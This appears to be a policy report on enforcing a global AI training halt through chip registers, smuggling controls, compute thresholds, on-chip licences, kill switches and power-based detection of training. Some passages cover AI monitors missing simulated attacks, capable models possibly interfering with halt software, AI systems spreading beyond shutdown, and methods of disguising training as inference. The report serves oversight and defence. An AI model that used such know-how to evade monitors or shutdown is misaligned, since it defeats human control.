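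Small clusters still pose a risk. Sixteen chips doing 400 trillion useful operations a second each would complete about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, well into the range where the extrapolated savings are large, though the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also points out that a long limit on compute might redirect research towards getting more out of small runs.

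A halt can also stop being worth keeping after it has begun. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop together while their stocks of chips keep growing. At first, the country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Two years later it would need less than six months, so the other country would have less time to discover the cheating and respond. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the agreement is worth keeping for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

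### Training without a large data centre

Developers could also avoid a threshold by dividing a large run among many small sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, which spreads the work across several clusters, from decentralised training, which pools computers contributed by a community. Both could make a run harder to detect and shut down.

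The obstacle is that ordinary home connections are far too slow for the constant exchange of results. Sevilla calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights over such connections would take 5,000 years. Newer methods let each site work alone for up to 500 steps before sharing a compressed summary of its changes, with some loss of quality. Sevilla estimates that a run across 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as a centralised one.

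The methods work at a moderate scale. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a model with 72 billion weights, since published by its developers, that volunteers trained over the internet, joining and leaving as they liked. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a smaller model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. MIRI's agreement used 25 gigabits a second as one test of whether separate chips form a single cluster, so that test alone would have missed a run like Google DeepMind's.

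At the end of 2025, the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models. Their compute had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but Sevilla doubts that their organisers can gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

A state or a rich company hiding its own chips would have more resources than volunteers. To counter this, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a limit on the memory in an unregistered cluster. According to its simulations, this would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and spread it over five times as many sites. The run would then need tens of thousands of sites, and somebody involved would probably reveal the operation. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, proposes forensic accounting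 as another countermeasure. All this assumes that governments have already found most of the world's chips, so distributed training is most dangerous where chip tracking has failed.

### Does an invisible deadline mean acting now?

A halt stops being enforceable when the smallest run that could produce a dangerous model becomes smaller than the smallest run that governments can detect. Barnett concludes that governments should act early because nobody can see the points of no return in advance. This is partly right, because governments cannot reliably predict which capabilities a run of a given size will produce. But inspectors can estimate what they are able to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest in *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post about their paper *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), that every enforcement measure may have a "breakdown point", a number of chips or FLOP below which it fails.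 Governments can also count missing chips and follow the growth of decentralised runs.

His argument also applies equally well at any date. An unseen deadline was as good a reason to act in 2020 as it is now, and it will be as good a reason in 2030 if nothing has happened by then. The argument supports cheap measures at any time, but it cannot establish how much governments should spend this year.

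The case for hurrying would be weaker if a test could reliably predict dangerous capabilities before training begins, or if experiments at much larger scale showed that algorithms improve little when compute stays fixed. A proven way to delete weights would also weaken it, by making one of the worst losses easier to reverse.

The most direct challenge would be evidence that governments can build the controls quickly. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes stopgap restrictions on data centres that might take about a year to implement. Its author guesses that any one of them would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that developers would need at least another year to find a way round it. Governments with two years' warning could therefore wait, though the author makes an exception for a period when AI is rapidly improving AI.

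A harder problem for Barnett is that preparation does little to prevent the losses he considers almost impossible to reverse. He recommends locating chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing monitoring, tracking capabilities and talking to China. These measures don't stop algorithms from improving or a company from training a dangerous model, though better information might give governments time to step in.

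The leading companies may well build a dangerous model before any hidden project does. Their training compute has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. With algorithms also improving threefold a year, what their compute can achieve grows 15-fold a year. If a dangerous model needs 100 times the compute of today's largest runs, they would reach it in about 1.7 years, while someone with a fixed amount of compute would need 4.2. Barnett warns that a regime which lets companies develop such models may fail to preserve the option to halt. To keep that option, governments might therefore have to forbid some training before they have decided on a general halt.

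Some of these losses have already happened with models that Barnett considers below the danger level. Nobody can withdraw Covenant-72B or the much stronger Kimi K3. Barnett treats existing models as safe enough to leave running, but his definition of danger includes any model that someone could adapt to give substantial help in building a catastrophic one. He doesn't say how much help is "substantial", and AI already writes most of Anthropic's code. If Kimi K3 meets the definition, a halt would already have to cover small clusters around the world. If it doesn't, a halt on training can still work, but it can't withdraw any stronger models released before it begins.

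## How would AI chips be registered and gathered into monitored data centres?

MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would gather nearly all AI chips into data centres that inspectors can visit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which would leave chips where they are and track each one from the factory. A government could start keeping the chip records needed for either plan today without ordering a halt.

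### Where can governments count chips?

Chips are easiest to count at the factory, because few companies can make them. In 2025, according to MIRI, Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC made around 90% of the most advanced processors, and most AI chips came from a process that probably only two or three plants could run. Those plants print circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that copying this supply chain would probably take even a technologically advanced country more than a decade. China already makes some notable AI chips, so inspectors would need access to its factories too.

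AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data. Two or three companies dominate the market for this memory. Each H100 carries 80 gigabytes, so memory sales offer a rough check on the number of processors a chipmaker reports. The memory also helps inspectors tell AI chips from phone chips made in the same plants.

Companies such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo then build the chips into servers. This stage is less concentrated, but these firms are large and keep sales records. The chips are harder to trace after the first sale, when servers may pass through distributors and brokers in several countries. They become easier to trace again once somebody installs thousands of them in one building, because they need so much power and cooling.

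Owners may later resell their chips or throw them away. Under MIRI's agreement, states would have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer, and inspectors could watch it. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, since somebody might repair them.

### What would a register record?

MIRI and the Pause Button propose different registers. MIRI wants each state to send an international body a list of every AI chip in its larger clusters, with the location, type, serial number and network connections. Owners would report to their own government, which would file the first list within 120 days of the agreement's start and update it at least every 90 days.

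Al Ramiah and colleagues would start by having manufacturers report how many chips they make, what the chips can do and who buys them. Each powerful chip would get a cryptographic identifier, and a central record would track its owner, location and declared use. The same regime would also track the machines and materials that chipmakers need, much as American law already requires companies to trace the origin of tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold from conflict zones.

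Cloud companies, which rent out chips, would also have to keep records of who uses them. Otherwise, a register would show that Amazon or Microsoft owns a chip, but not who is training a model on it. Al Ramiah and colleagues borrow the "know your customer" rule from banking. A cloud company would verify the identity of anyone renting more than a set amount of compute, ask what the project is, keep logs and report anything suspicious. Banks take the rule seriously because the fines are large. TD Bank had to pay $1.3 billion in 2024 for failing to apply it.

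Each register would miss some chips. MIRI's would omit chips people own in small numbers, and states would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to notice when somebody buys enough of them to form a cluster. The Pause Button's record starts at the factory, so it would miss the millions of chips companies have already sold. Those older chips matter a great deal for a halt in the next few years, and MIRI's plan to search for them is more realistic.

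### How would inspectors check the entries?

Most checks compare one record with another. Inspectors can compare a factory's production logs with customs papers, and a server company's sales with its customers' declarations. If a company bought 5,000 chips but declares 4,000, it has to explain where the other 1,000 went.

Power use is harder to falsify. An H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as the average American home, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site like that needs large transmission lines, which are visible in satellite images. MIRI suggests that inspectors could also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that none has become a secret data centre. An owner could generate power on site instead, but powering 10,000 chips would take about a tanker truck of diesel every day, according to a calculation on the book's website.

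These methods don't work for small clusters. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, which is too little to stand out. MIRI thinks intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000 H100s, is unsure about sites with 1,000, and expects finding those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. To find clusters that small, governments would depend on sales records, informers and interviews with the technicians who install cooling systems.

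A chip could also report its own location. In a ping-based check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow network can make the chip look further away than it is, but nobody can make it look much closer, provided it signs its reply with a secret key that cannot be copied. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions a demonstration on H100s.

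Such a location check could show whether a chip is in Singapore or Shanghai, but not which warehouse it is in. It also couldn't locate a chip that never goes online, so officials would have to search for it. MIRI adds that chips now in use would need a firmware update, which owners could refuse to install, and that a determined state could probably defeat the security of current chips. Governments could discourage refusal by bundling location checks with important security fixes, which might work on companies but is unlikely to work on a state hiding its own project.

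### Smuggled chips

Officials have already lost track of some chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). The Justice Department is also investigating.

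Smugglers usually declare that the chips are going to a permitted country, often in Southeast Asia, and then ship them on to China, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. GeoComply sells location checks, so it has an interest in the problem looking solvable, but a ping-based check does suit this method well, because the chip would have to respond from the country on its paperwork.

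MIRI said in November 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. It gave no method for this estimate. The low end is less than 1% of the world's AI chips by Epoch AI's count, and the high end is more than 6%. Even 100,000 would fill five clusters, each big enough to train a very large model.

Officials could narrow the range by collecting several years of sales records from chipmakers, server companies and distributors, working out how many chips each country should have, and subtracting those that inspectors can find. The remainder would include chips that owners had lost or scrapped, so it would be an upper limit on the number in secret use. MIRI suggests reducing this number by buying chips, including broken ones, from people who come forward, offering cheap electricity to owners who move their chips to a monitored site, and watching repair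 shops. Police could also pose as buyers or sellers. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who report smuggling, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026).

Stopping smuggling would not keep Chinese developers from using the chips, because they can also rent them in other countries. Customer checks by cloud companies address renting better than location checks do, because a rented chip is where its owner says it is.

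### Gathering the chips

MIRI's agreement would require states to move any cluster larger than 16 H100s into a monitored facility, or convert the building that houses it into one. Other AI chips would count according to their speed relative to an H100. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links that carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on a job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals, but a single rack of newer Nvidia chips can exceed the limit.

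Most chips would stay where they are. Large data centres would keep their owners and much of their business, but cameras and inspectors would monitor them. Companies with small clusters would have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, which MIRI considers a modest burden because cloud customers already work this way. Inspectors should be able to reach every site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

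Once they have the chips under watch, inspectors would enforce limits on training:

| Compute used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Over 10²³ FLOP spent on modifying a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |

MIRI uses compute as a proxy for capabilities, which nobody can reliably predict before training. Its upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier when MIRI chose the number, took about three times as much compute, and between 50 and 100 models were over the limit by mid-2025. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention that regulatory proposals often cite a ceiling ten times higher, at 10²⁵ FLOP.

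The international body could allow exemptions for work it considers safe, such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing. Some exempt training runs could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. People could also keep using existing models, which is the main reason to gather the chips rather than destroy them.

### How fast could it happen?

MIRI would start with the largest clusters. Its deadlines closely match the time that a cluster of each size would need for a forbidden training run:

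| Clusters larger than | Under monitoring by | Time for a cluster of this size to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Most useful ways to find them at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Satellites, sales records, inspections |
| 1,000 H100s | Day 10 | 12 days | Sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 H100s | Day 100 | 117 days | Mandatory reports, inspections, interviews |
| 16 H100s | Year 2 | 2 years | Mandatory reports, payments to owners, police stings |

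The first steps would cover most of the world's chips. The last step would be the slowest, and MIRI's documents set inconsistent deadlines for it. The treaty text gives states 120 days to gather every cluster above the limit, while the timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters. Two years is more believable, because few methods work well on clusters that small.

The timetable also assumes that, before the agreement starts, governments are already monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100s, have trained inspectors, and have prepared buildings for chips that have to move. This preparation matters more for small clusters, because finding them takes months of investigation and housing their chips may require new buildings. MIRI thinks governments could locate the large data centres within days or weeks even without preparation. A government that waited for a crisis could probably put inspectors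 into the biggest sites fairly soon, but it would know little about the rest.

Gathering chips might become unnecessary if they could reliably report or limit what they do. MIRI estimates that on-chip controls good enough to resist a cautious state would take two to five years to develop, plus time to make new chips or modify old ones. Modifying old chips would be faster if governments already knew where they were, so a register would be useful even if governments never gathered the chips.

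The Pause Button relies more heavily on such controls, some of which need years of research. It also proposes capping how many powerful chips factories may produce, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled drugs. That would disrupt owners less than MIRI's plan but would do little about the chips already in use. Physical inspection is the safer basis for a halt within the next two or three years.

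### What could someone train just under the limit?

Suppose that someone runs 16 H100s for a year without telling anybody. Each chip can do almost 2,000 trillion low-precision operations a second, and MIRI assumes that half of them are useful. The total is:

16 chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 5 × 10²³ FLOP

That is half of the upper limit. At six FLOP per weight for each fragment of text, it is enough to train a model with 8 billion weights on ten trillion fragments. A model with a trillion weights would need 125 times as much compute for the same text.

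The run would become illegal after about a week, when it passed 10²² FLOP without approval, but no inspector would be monitoring those chips. With today's methods, the resulting model would be far behind the frontier, and MIRI considers that risk acceptable as long as the agreement also restricts research into better algorithms.

Modifying an existing model is a more serious problem. The same 16 chips would reach the limit of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so somebody who had downloaded a strong open model could then improve it by more than the agreement allows without a monitored data centre. MIRI says the cluster limit might have to fall to 8 H100s, but that would only double the time to 146 days. It would also double the number of secret clusters that escape the easier searches. The problem will become more serious as published models get stronger.

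### What the law requires in December 2026

The United States has no general register of AI chips, but it briefly had the beginnings of one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters, initially those able to do 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports regular, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

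The nearest replacement is the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling measure that is not yet law. In July 2026, senators were expected to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled his support for the bills, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports. His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The act has a good chance of becoming law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

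The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of verifying whether exported chips have gone somewhere illegal. The department could choose ping-based checks or settle for inspections of the buyer's premises. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have let an American company comply by certifying that it still controlled all its chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. The criticism is sound, but the Commerce Department could fix the problem in its own rules.

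Chipmakers have publicly questioned whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). He has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's conduct supports his account. On 30 November the company said it would require foreign firms that specialise in renting out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which, Faisal reports, can track processors for US government audits.

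The act's biggest weakness as a tool for a halt is that it covers only chips outside the United States. Officials would know more about a data centre in Malaysia than about one in Texas, although the leading American developers depend heavily on domestic data centres. Extending the records to domestic chips would be technically easy, because the same manufacturers sell chips at home and abroad, but Congress would need a reason other than preventing smuggling.

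Of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines, which would help keep production concentrated. The Commerce Department has also proposed requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers, which Al Ramiah and colleagues see as a precedent for wider checks.

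European and Chinese rules give governments more information about models than about chips, and inspectors could not use them to work out which buildings to visit. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold the European Commission can change without a new law. China requires developers of public generative AI services to file them with its internet regulator.

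### Privacy and safety

Companies have good reasons to object to inspectors in their data centres, where the chips may hold medical records, trade secrets or the weights of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Supporters of the Chip Security Act say that location checks don't reveal any of this, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that the checks protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. The Fund is a campaign group, but its claim is plausible for a simple ping, which needs to carry only a signature and a time. A register of owners and locations is also much less intrusive than monitoring what the chips are doing.

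Under MIRI's full plan, a developer who wanted to train a model with more than 10²² FLOP would have to show inspectors all the training code and data. The international body could also ask for copies of the model, including the finished version. MIRI proposes access logs, on-site reviews and a ban on inspectors carrying away storage devices, but it concedes that verification could leak sensitive information. Companies would be right to worry about leaks with both American and Chinese inspectors in the building. This is a reason to build the register now and leave the deeper inspections until a government orders a halt.

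The other objection is that gathering chips creates targets for bombs, sabotage and theft. MIRI partly intends this, because it would let other states more easily disable the chips of a country that broke the agreement. A hostile government could also attack a country that had kept the agreement. But the largest data centres are already visible from space, and the small clusters that would have to move hold a minor share of the world's chips, so gathering them would add little to what an attacker could destroy.

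A detailed list of sites and serial numbers might be more useful to an attacker than the buildings themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union handled this problem under the 1991 START I treaty on nuclear weapons by exchanging the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic arms in a classified agreement. States could likewise give inspectors the exact addresses in a chip register and publish only national totals.

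## What would actually stop a training run?

The ping-based location checks that the Chip Security Act would allow can show where a chip is, but they cannot slow it down or switch it off, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 interventions that could contribute to a halt, with a preliminary rating of how ready the technology for each one is. "High" means that no technical obstacle remains, "medium" that the intervention needs significant work, and "low" that nobody has a working prototype.

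| Purpose | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find chips | Track shipments; inspect data centres; monitor them continuously | Gather chips in declared data centres | Chips that report their location |
| Control chip production | Watch for new factories; verifiably close factories | Restrict equipment and materials; inspect factories | Check that new chips contain on-chip controls |
| Control how people use chips | Set compute thresholds; impose restrictions at the data centre | Set capability thresholds; decide which data centres to monitor; make inference-only chips | On-chip control; monitoring software; limits on home computers |
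| Oversee developers | Capability reports; outside testing; whistleblowers; espionage | Safety inspections; auditors inside companies | Automated auditors |
| Keep models from spreading | Controlled access; limits on open release | Security for weights and for algorithms | Models that run only on certain chips; models that nobody can modify |
| Restrict research | Track key researchers; forbid AI models to help with AI research | Ban some lines of research; monitor researchers' work | None |

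The ratings cover technology but not politics. Closing chip factories is rated as ready because rivals could confirm it by satellite, although no government has agreed to do it. All existing chips would keep running, but Barnett and colleagues think a closure might still delay dangerous AI by decades if it came soon enough.

The entry for restrictions at the data centre is very broad, covering switches that disable chips, limits on the links between them, and measurements that identify what the chips are doing. A high rating makes sense for cutting the power, but researchers are still testing ways to identify what a single chip is doing.

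### Four ways to stop a run

The times below are rough estimates and assume that whoever receives the order obeys it.

| Means | Who acts | Time to take effect | What stops | What continues | Available in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop order | The developer's engineers | Minutes | Whatever they choose | Other developers' work | Yes |
| Cloud cut-off | The company renting out the chips | Minutes to hours | Everything the customer runs there | Work on other chips | Yes |
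| Disconnection | Site staff, with inspectors present | Hours, if inspectors are nearby | Training, inference or both | Work at undeclared sites | The equipment, but not the inspectors |
| On-chip licence | A licensing authority | Days or weeks | Usually everything on the chip | Work on chips without the control | No |

Developers already know how to stop a training run because they do it when chips fail. They save the model's state at intervals so that they can resume with little lost work. This makes a mistaken halt less harmful, but it also means a halt lasts only as long as the company obeys it, and outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

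Stopping a misbehaving AI agent is harder because somebody has to notice the misbehavior first. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI introduced an AI monitor that reads agents' reasoning and alerts staff. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. OpenAI has since built a central system that can cut off a job's output in under a minute. At Anthropic, automated monitors missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials. A government that has decided to halt training doesn't need such alarms, but it still depends on software that a capable model might be able to interfere with.

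A cloud provider can stop a customer's training run without the customer's help. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers this usable today, since providers already suspend accounts. But the customer can move to a provider in another country, and the method doesn't work on a developer with its own data centres. Google is both a developer and a cloud provider, so a government would have to order Google to cut itself off. Suspending an account would also shut down any services the customer runs there. A provider could instead restrict the customer to small, separate groups of chips, which can run a model but are poorly suited to training a large one.

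Inspectors at a data centre could stop everything by cutting the power, including the backup supply. If they cut only the internet connection, customers would lose access but training may continue, because the chips and the training data are in the building. Removing the fast links between racks of servers would stop a frontier training run, which depends on them, but customers might keep access, because a single rack can often run a model by itself. Inspectors could seal the disconnected cables and check them later.

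This last option is the most promising for a halt that spares existing services. It wouldn't prevent small training runs within a rack or stop people from modifying existing models. Operators may use the fast links to serve their largest models efficiently. Before a government relies on this method, operators should therefore test how much service a site would lose.

Stop orders and cloud cut-offs could be used in a halt as soon as the law provides for them. Disconnection needs no new technology, but training inspectors and rehearsing could take months. Barnett and colleagues think AI systems that exist only in data centres would be fairly straightforward to shut down, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread to personal computers.

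### How does an operating licence work?

Inspectors cannot disconnect chips they cannot find. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed putting a security module in each advanced AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating without an up-to-date licence from the manufacturer or a regulator, so the control would also reach hidden chips.

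Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, works out a simple version. The licence is a small file with a digital signature that only the regulator can produce. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The chip starts up and looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this particular chip, has a higher number than any licence it has used before, and carries the regulator's signature.
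3. It records the licence as used and adds the allowance to a meter. In Petrie's example the allowance is 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second, that lasts six to eight days.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.
5. If it finds none, it requests one and refuses to compute until a valid licence arrives.

The regulator orders a halt by no longer issuing licences. The main attraction of this design is that the regulator doesn't have to send a signal to the chips. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" command to an offline chip in an unknown place. A smuggled chip with this control would stop when its allowance ran out.

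The disadvantage is that the halt takes as long as the licences last. If renewal dates were spread evenly over a week, a run on 20,000 chips would lose about two chips a minute, and its operator could carry on for a while with the rest. Shorter licences would make a halt faster, but then a broken connection to the regulator could shut down legitimate work. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time for repairs.

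An owner who expected a halt might also stockpile licences. Regulators could refuse to issue more without proof that the chip had used its old ones. A current chip may also have only enough permanent memory to record tens or hundreds of used licences. With room for 100 over a five-year life, each licence would have to last about 18 days. The 2025 design deals with both problems by having the chip generate a random number for each request. The regulator signs a licence for that number alone, so the owner cannot save it for later or use it twice.

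CNAS notes that governments wouldn't have to use these controls as soon as chips had them. A regulator could renew every licence automatically for years and stop only if a government ordered a halt. This is very close to a prepared halt, although every chip would depend on the renewal system even when no halt was in force.

### Could a chip stop training but allow inference?

A licence that counts clock cycles does not distinguish between training and inference, so withholding it stops both. Ansari describes an alternative proposed by the research organisation RAND, in which a chip without a licence would slow to 1% of its normal performance. Twenty thousand such chips would do the work of 200 at full speed, which is far too little for a frontier training run but enough to keep a few essential services going.

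In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated a more adjustable version on a model of Nvidia's older A100 chip. They restricted the memory close to the processor, for example by shrinking it or delaying its responses. Cutting a resource to an eighth, or making the delay eight times longer, reduced performance by up to 80%. A control like this could help pace AI development as well as halt it. But the simulations covered only inference, so they don't show how much a training run would slow down.

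Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would be more selective. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and check the instructions and data passing in and out. It could count the FLOP in a training run and stop the run when it reached a limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also describes time-limited licences for particular activities, such as very large training runs, which an authority could refuse to renew while other work continued. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip.

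Chips could also limit how fast they exchange data with each other. In one proposal that Ansari describes, a chip would exchange data quickly only within an approved group, or pod, and at less than eight gigabits (one gigabyte) a second with any other chip. This is meant to prevent people from combining many chips for training while leaving each pod free to run models. However, Google DeepMind's run across four regions used links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, so the limit would not have stopped it if pods were as large as its regional clusters. The limit might work better with much smaller pods, but Ansari found no analysis of what limit would block frontier training and still allow other large computing jobs.

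### What have prototypes shown?

Engineers have tested parts of these controls, but no published test shows a data-centre chip with a secure off-switch. In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security used the security module in an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, but this did not control the operation of the chip itself (Wired, 2024). Developers demonstrated an early flexHEG in November 2024, but *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting newsletter from early 2026, found no active flexHEG projects.

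The most complete test of a stop command is in a Princeton thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026). Forzani added a kill switch to the circuit-level code of two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The switch accepted genuine commands and rejected copies of old ones. Once a command arrived, checking it took about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a millionth of a second at the speed of a modern chip. The circuit would take up less than a millionth of the chip's area. Forzani also tried hiding commands inside ordinary sentences, but statistical analysis could detect them.

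None of these tests shows that the controls would withstand a determined owner. CNAS warned that chipmakers don't typically design commercial security features to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Petrie's 2025 design would put thousands of independent security blocks in each chip, so that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. This is a sensible defence, but nobody has built the chip and tested it against attackers. Governments would also have to confirm that a factory had made the chip as designed. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the available methods and found that none is sufficient by itself.

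### How long until most chips have the controls?

CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop adequate hardware security. Ansari cites a further 4 years before enough chips have it. If the companies started now, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

New chips could make up most of the stock sooner, because the stock is growing so fast. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, chips sold after a rule took effect would supply 90% of all AI compute two years later. The older chips would supply the other 10% and would still work. The 15.7 million H100 equivalents that existed in late 2025 could fill 785 clusters of 20,000. So even if most chips had controls, a halt would also require governments to monitor the older chips, add controls to them or retire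 them.

The quickest way to add controls is through firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware licence could reach new and existing chips within 12 months in the best case. Nvidia's H100 already appears to have the main features such a licence needs, since it rejects firmware that Nvidia has not signed and can refuse older versions. But Nvidia objects to kill switches, so a government would probably have to require one. Owners would also have to install the update, and smugglers would have a strong incentive to avoid it.

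Physical attacks could defeat a firmware licence, though Petrie expects them to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Firmware licences would suit companies that want to stay within the law, but those companies tend to have large, visible data centres, where inspectors could disconnect the chips anyway. For a halt in the next few years, the licences would mainly be a backup to inspectors.

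### Telling training from inference

If inspectors cannot tell training from inference, they have to stop both or accept that some training will continue. Stopping both would cut off hospitals, businesses and anyone else who relies on existing models, and a government would be much slower to order such a halt.

Simple clues don't reliably distinguish training from inference. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), inference for the public rises and falls with people's daily routines, while large training runs draw close to full power for days or months. But AI agents doing research around the clock could also draw steady power. Inspectors can't rely on the precision of the calculations either, because developers sometimes train at the low precision common in inference. Watching for changes to the weights in a chip's memory would be more direct, and *Mechanisms to Verify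 International Agreements About AI Development* puts this method less than three years away.

Training also has a distinctive power pattern. Each update to the weights moves a lot of data but involves little calculation, so the chip briefly draws less power. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples. Their detector distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it.

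The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. They tested each disguise with a detector trained on the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of the samples for three of the disguises. For the fourth, in which the chip trained a small part of a model in short bursts between stretches of inference, it caught only 48% to 88%, depending on the model. Adding a check for the drop in power raised this to at least 98%.

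*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that compares a GPU's supply current with recordings made during permitted work and flags anything that looks different. On one H200, the method found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for large groups of chips raising alarms at the same time.

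The method also depends on setting the alarm level with recordings that contain no training. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about half an hour of these recordings, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no warning. Inspectors would need to know what a chip was running while they recorded it, which is the problem they were trying to solve. They could make the recordings on their own chip, but nobody has shown that the method transfers from one chip to another.

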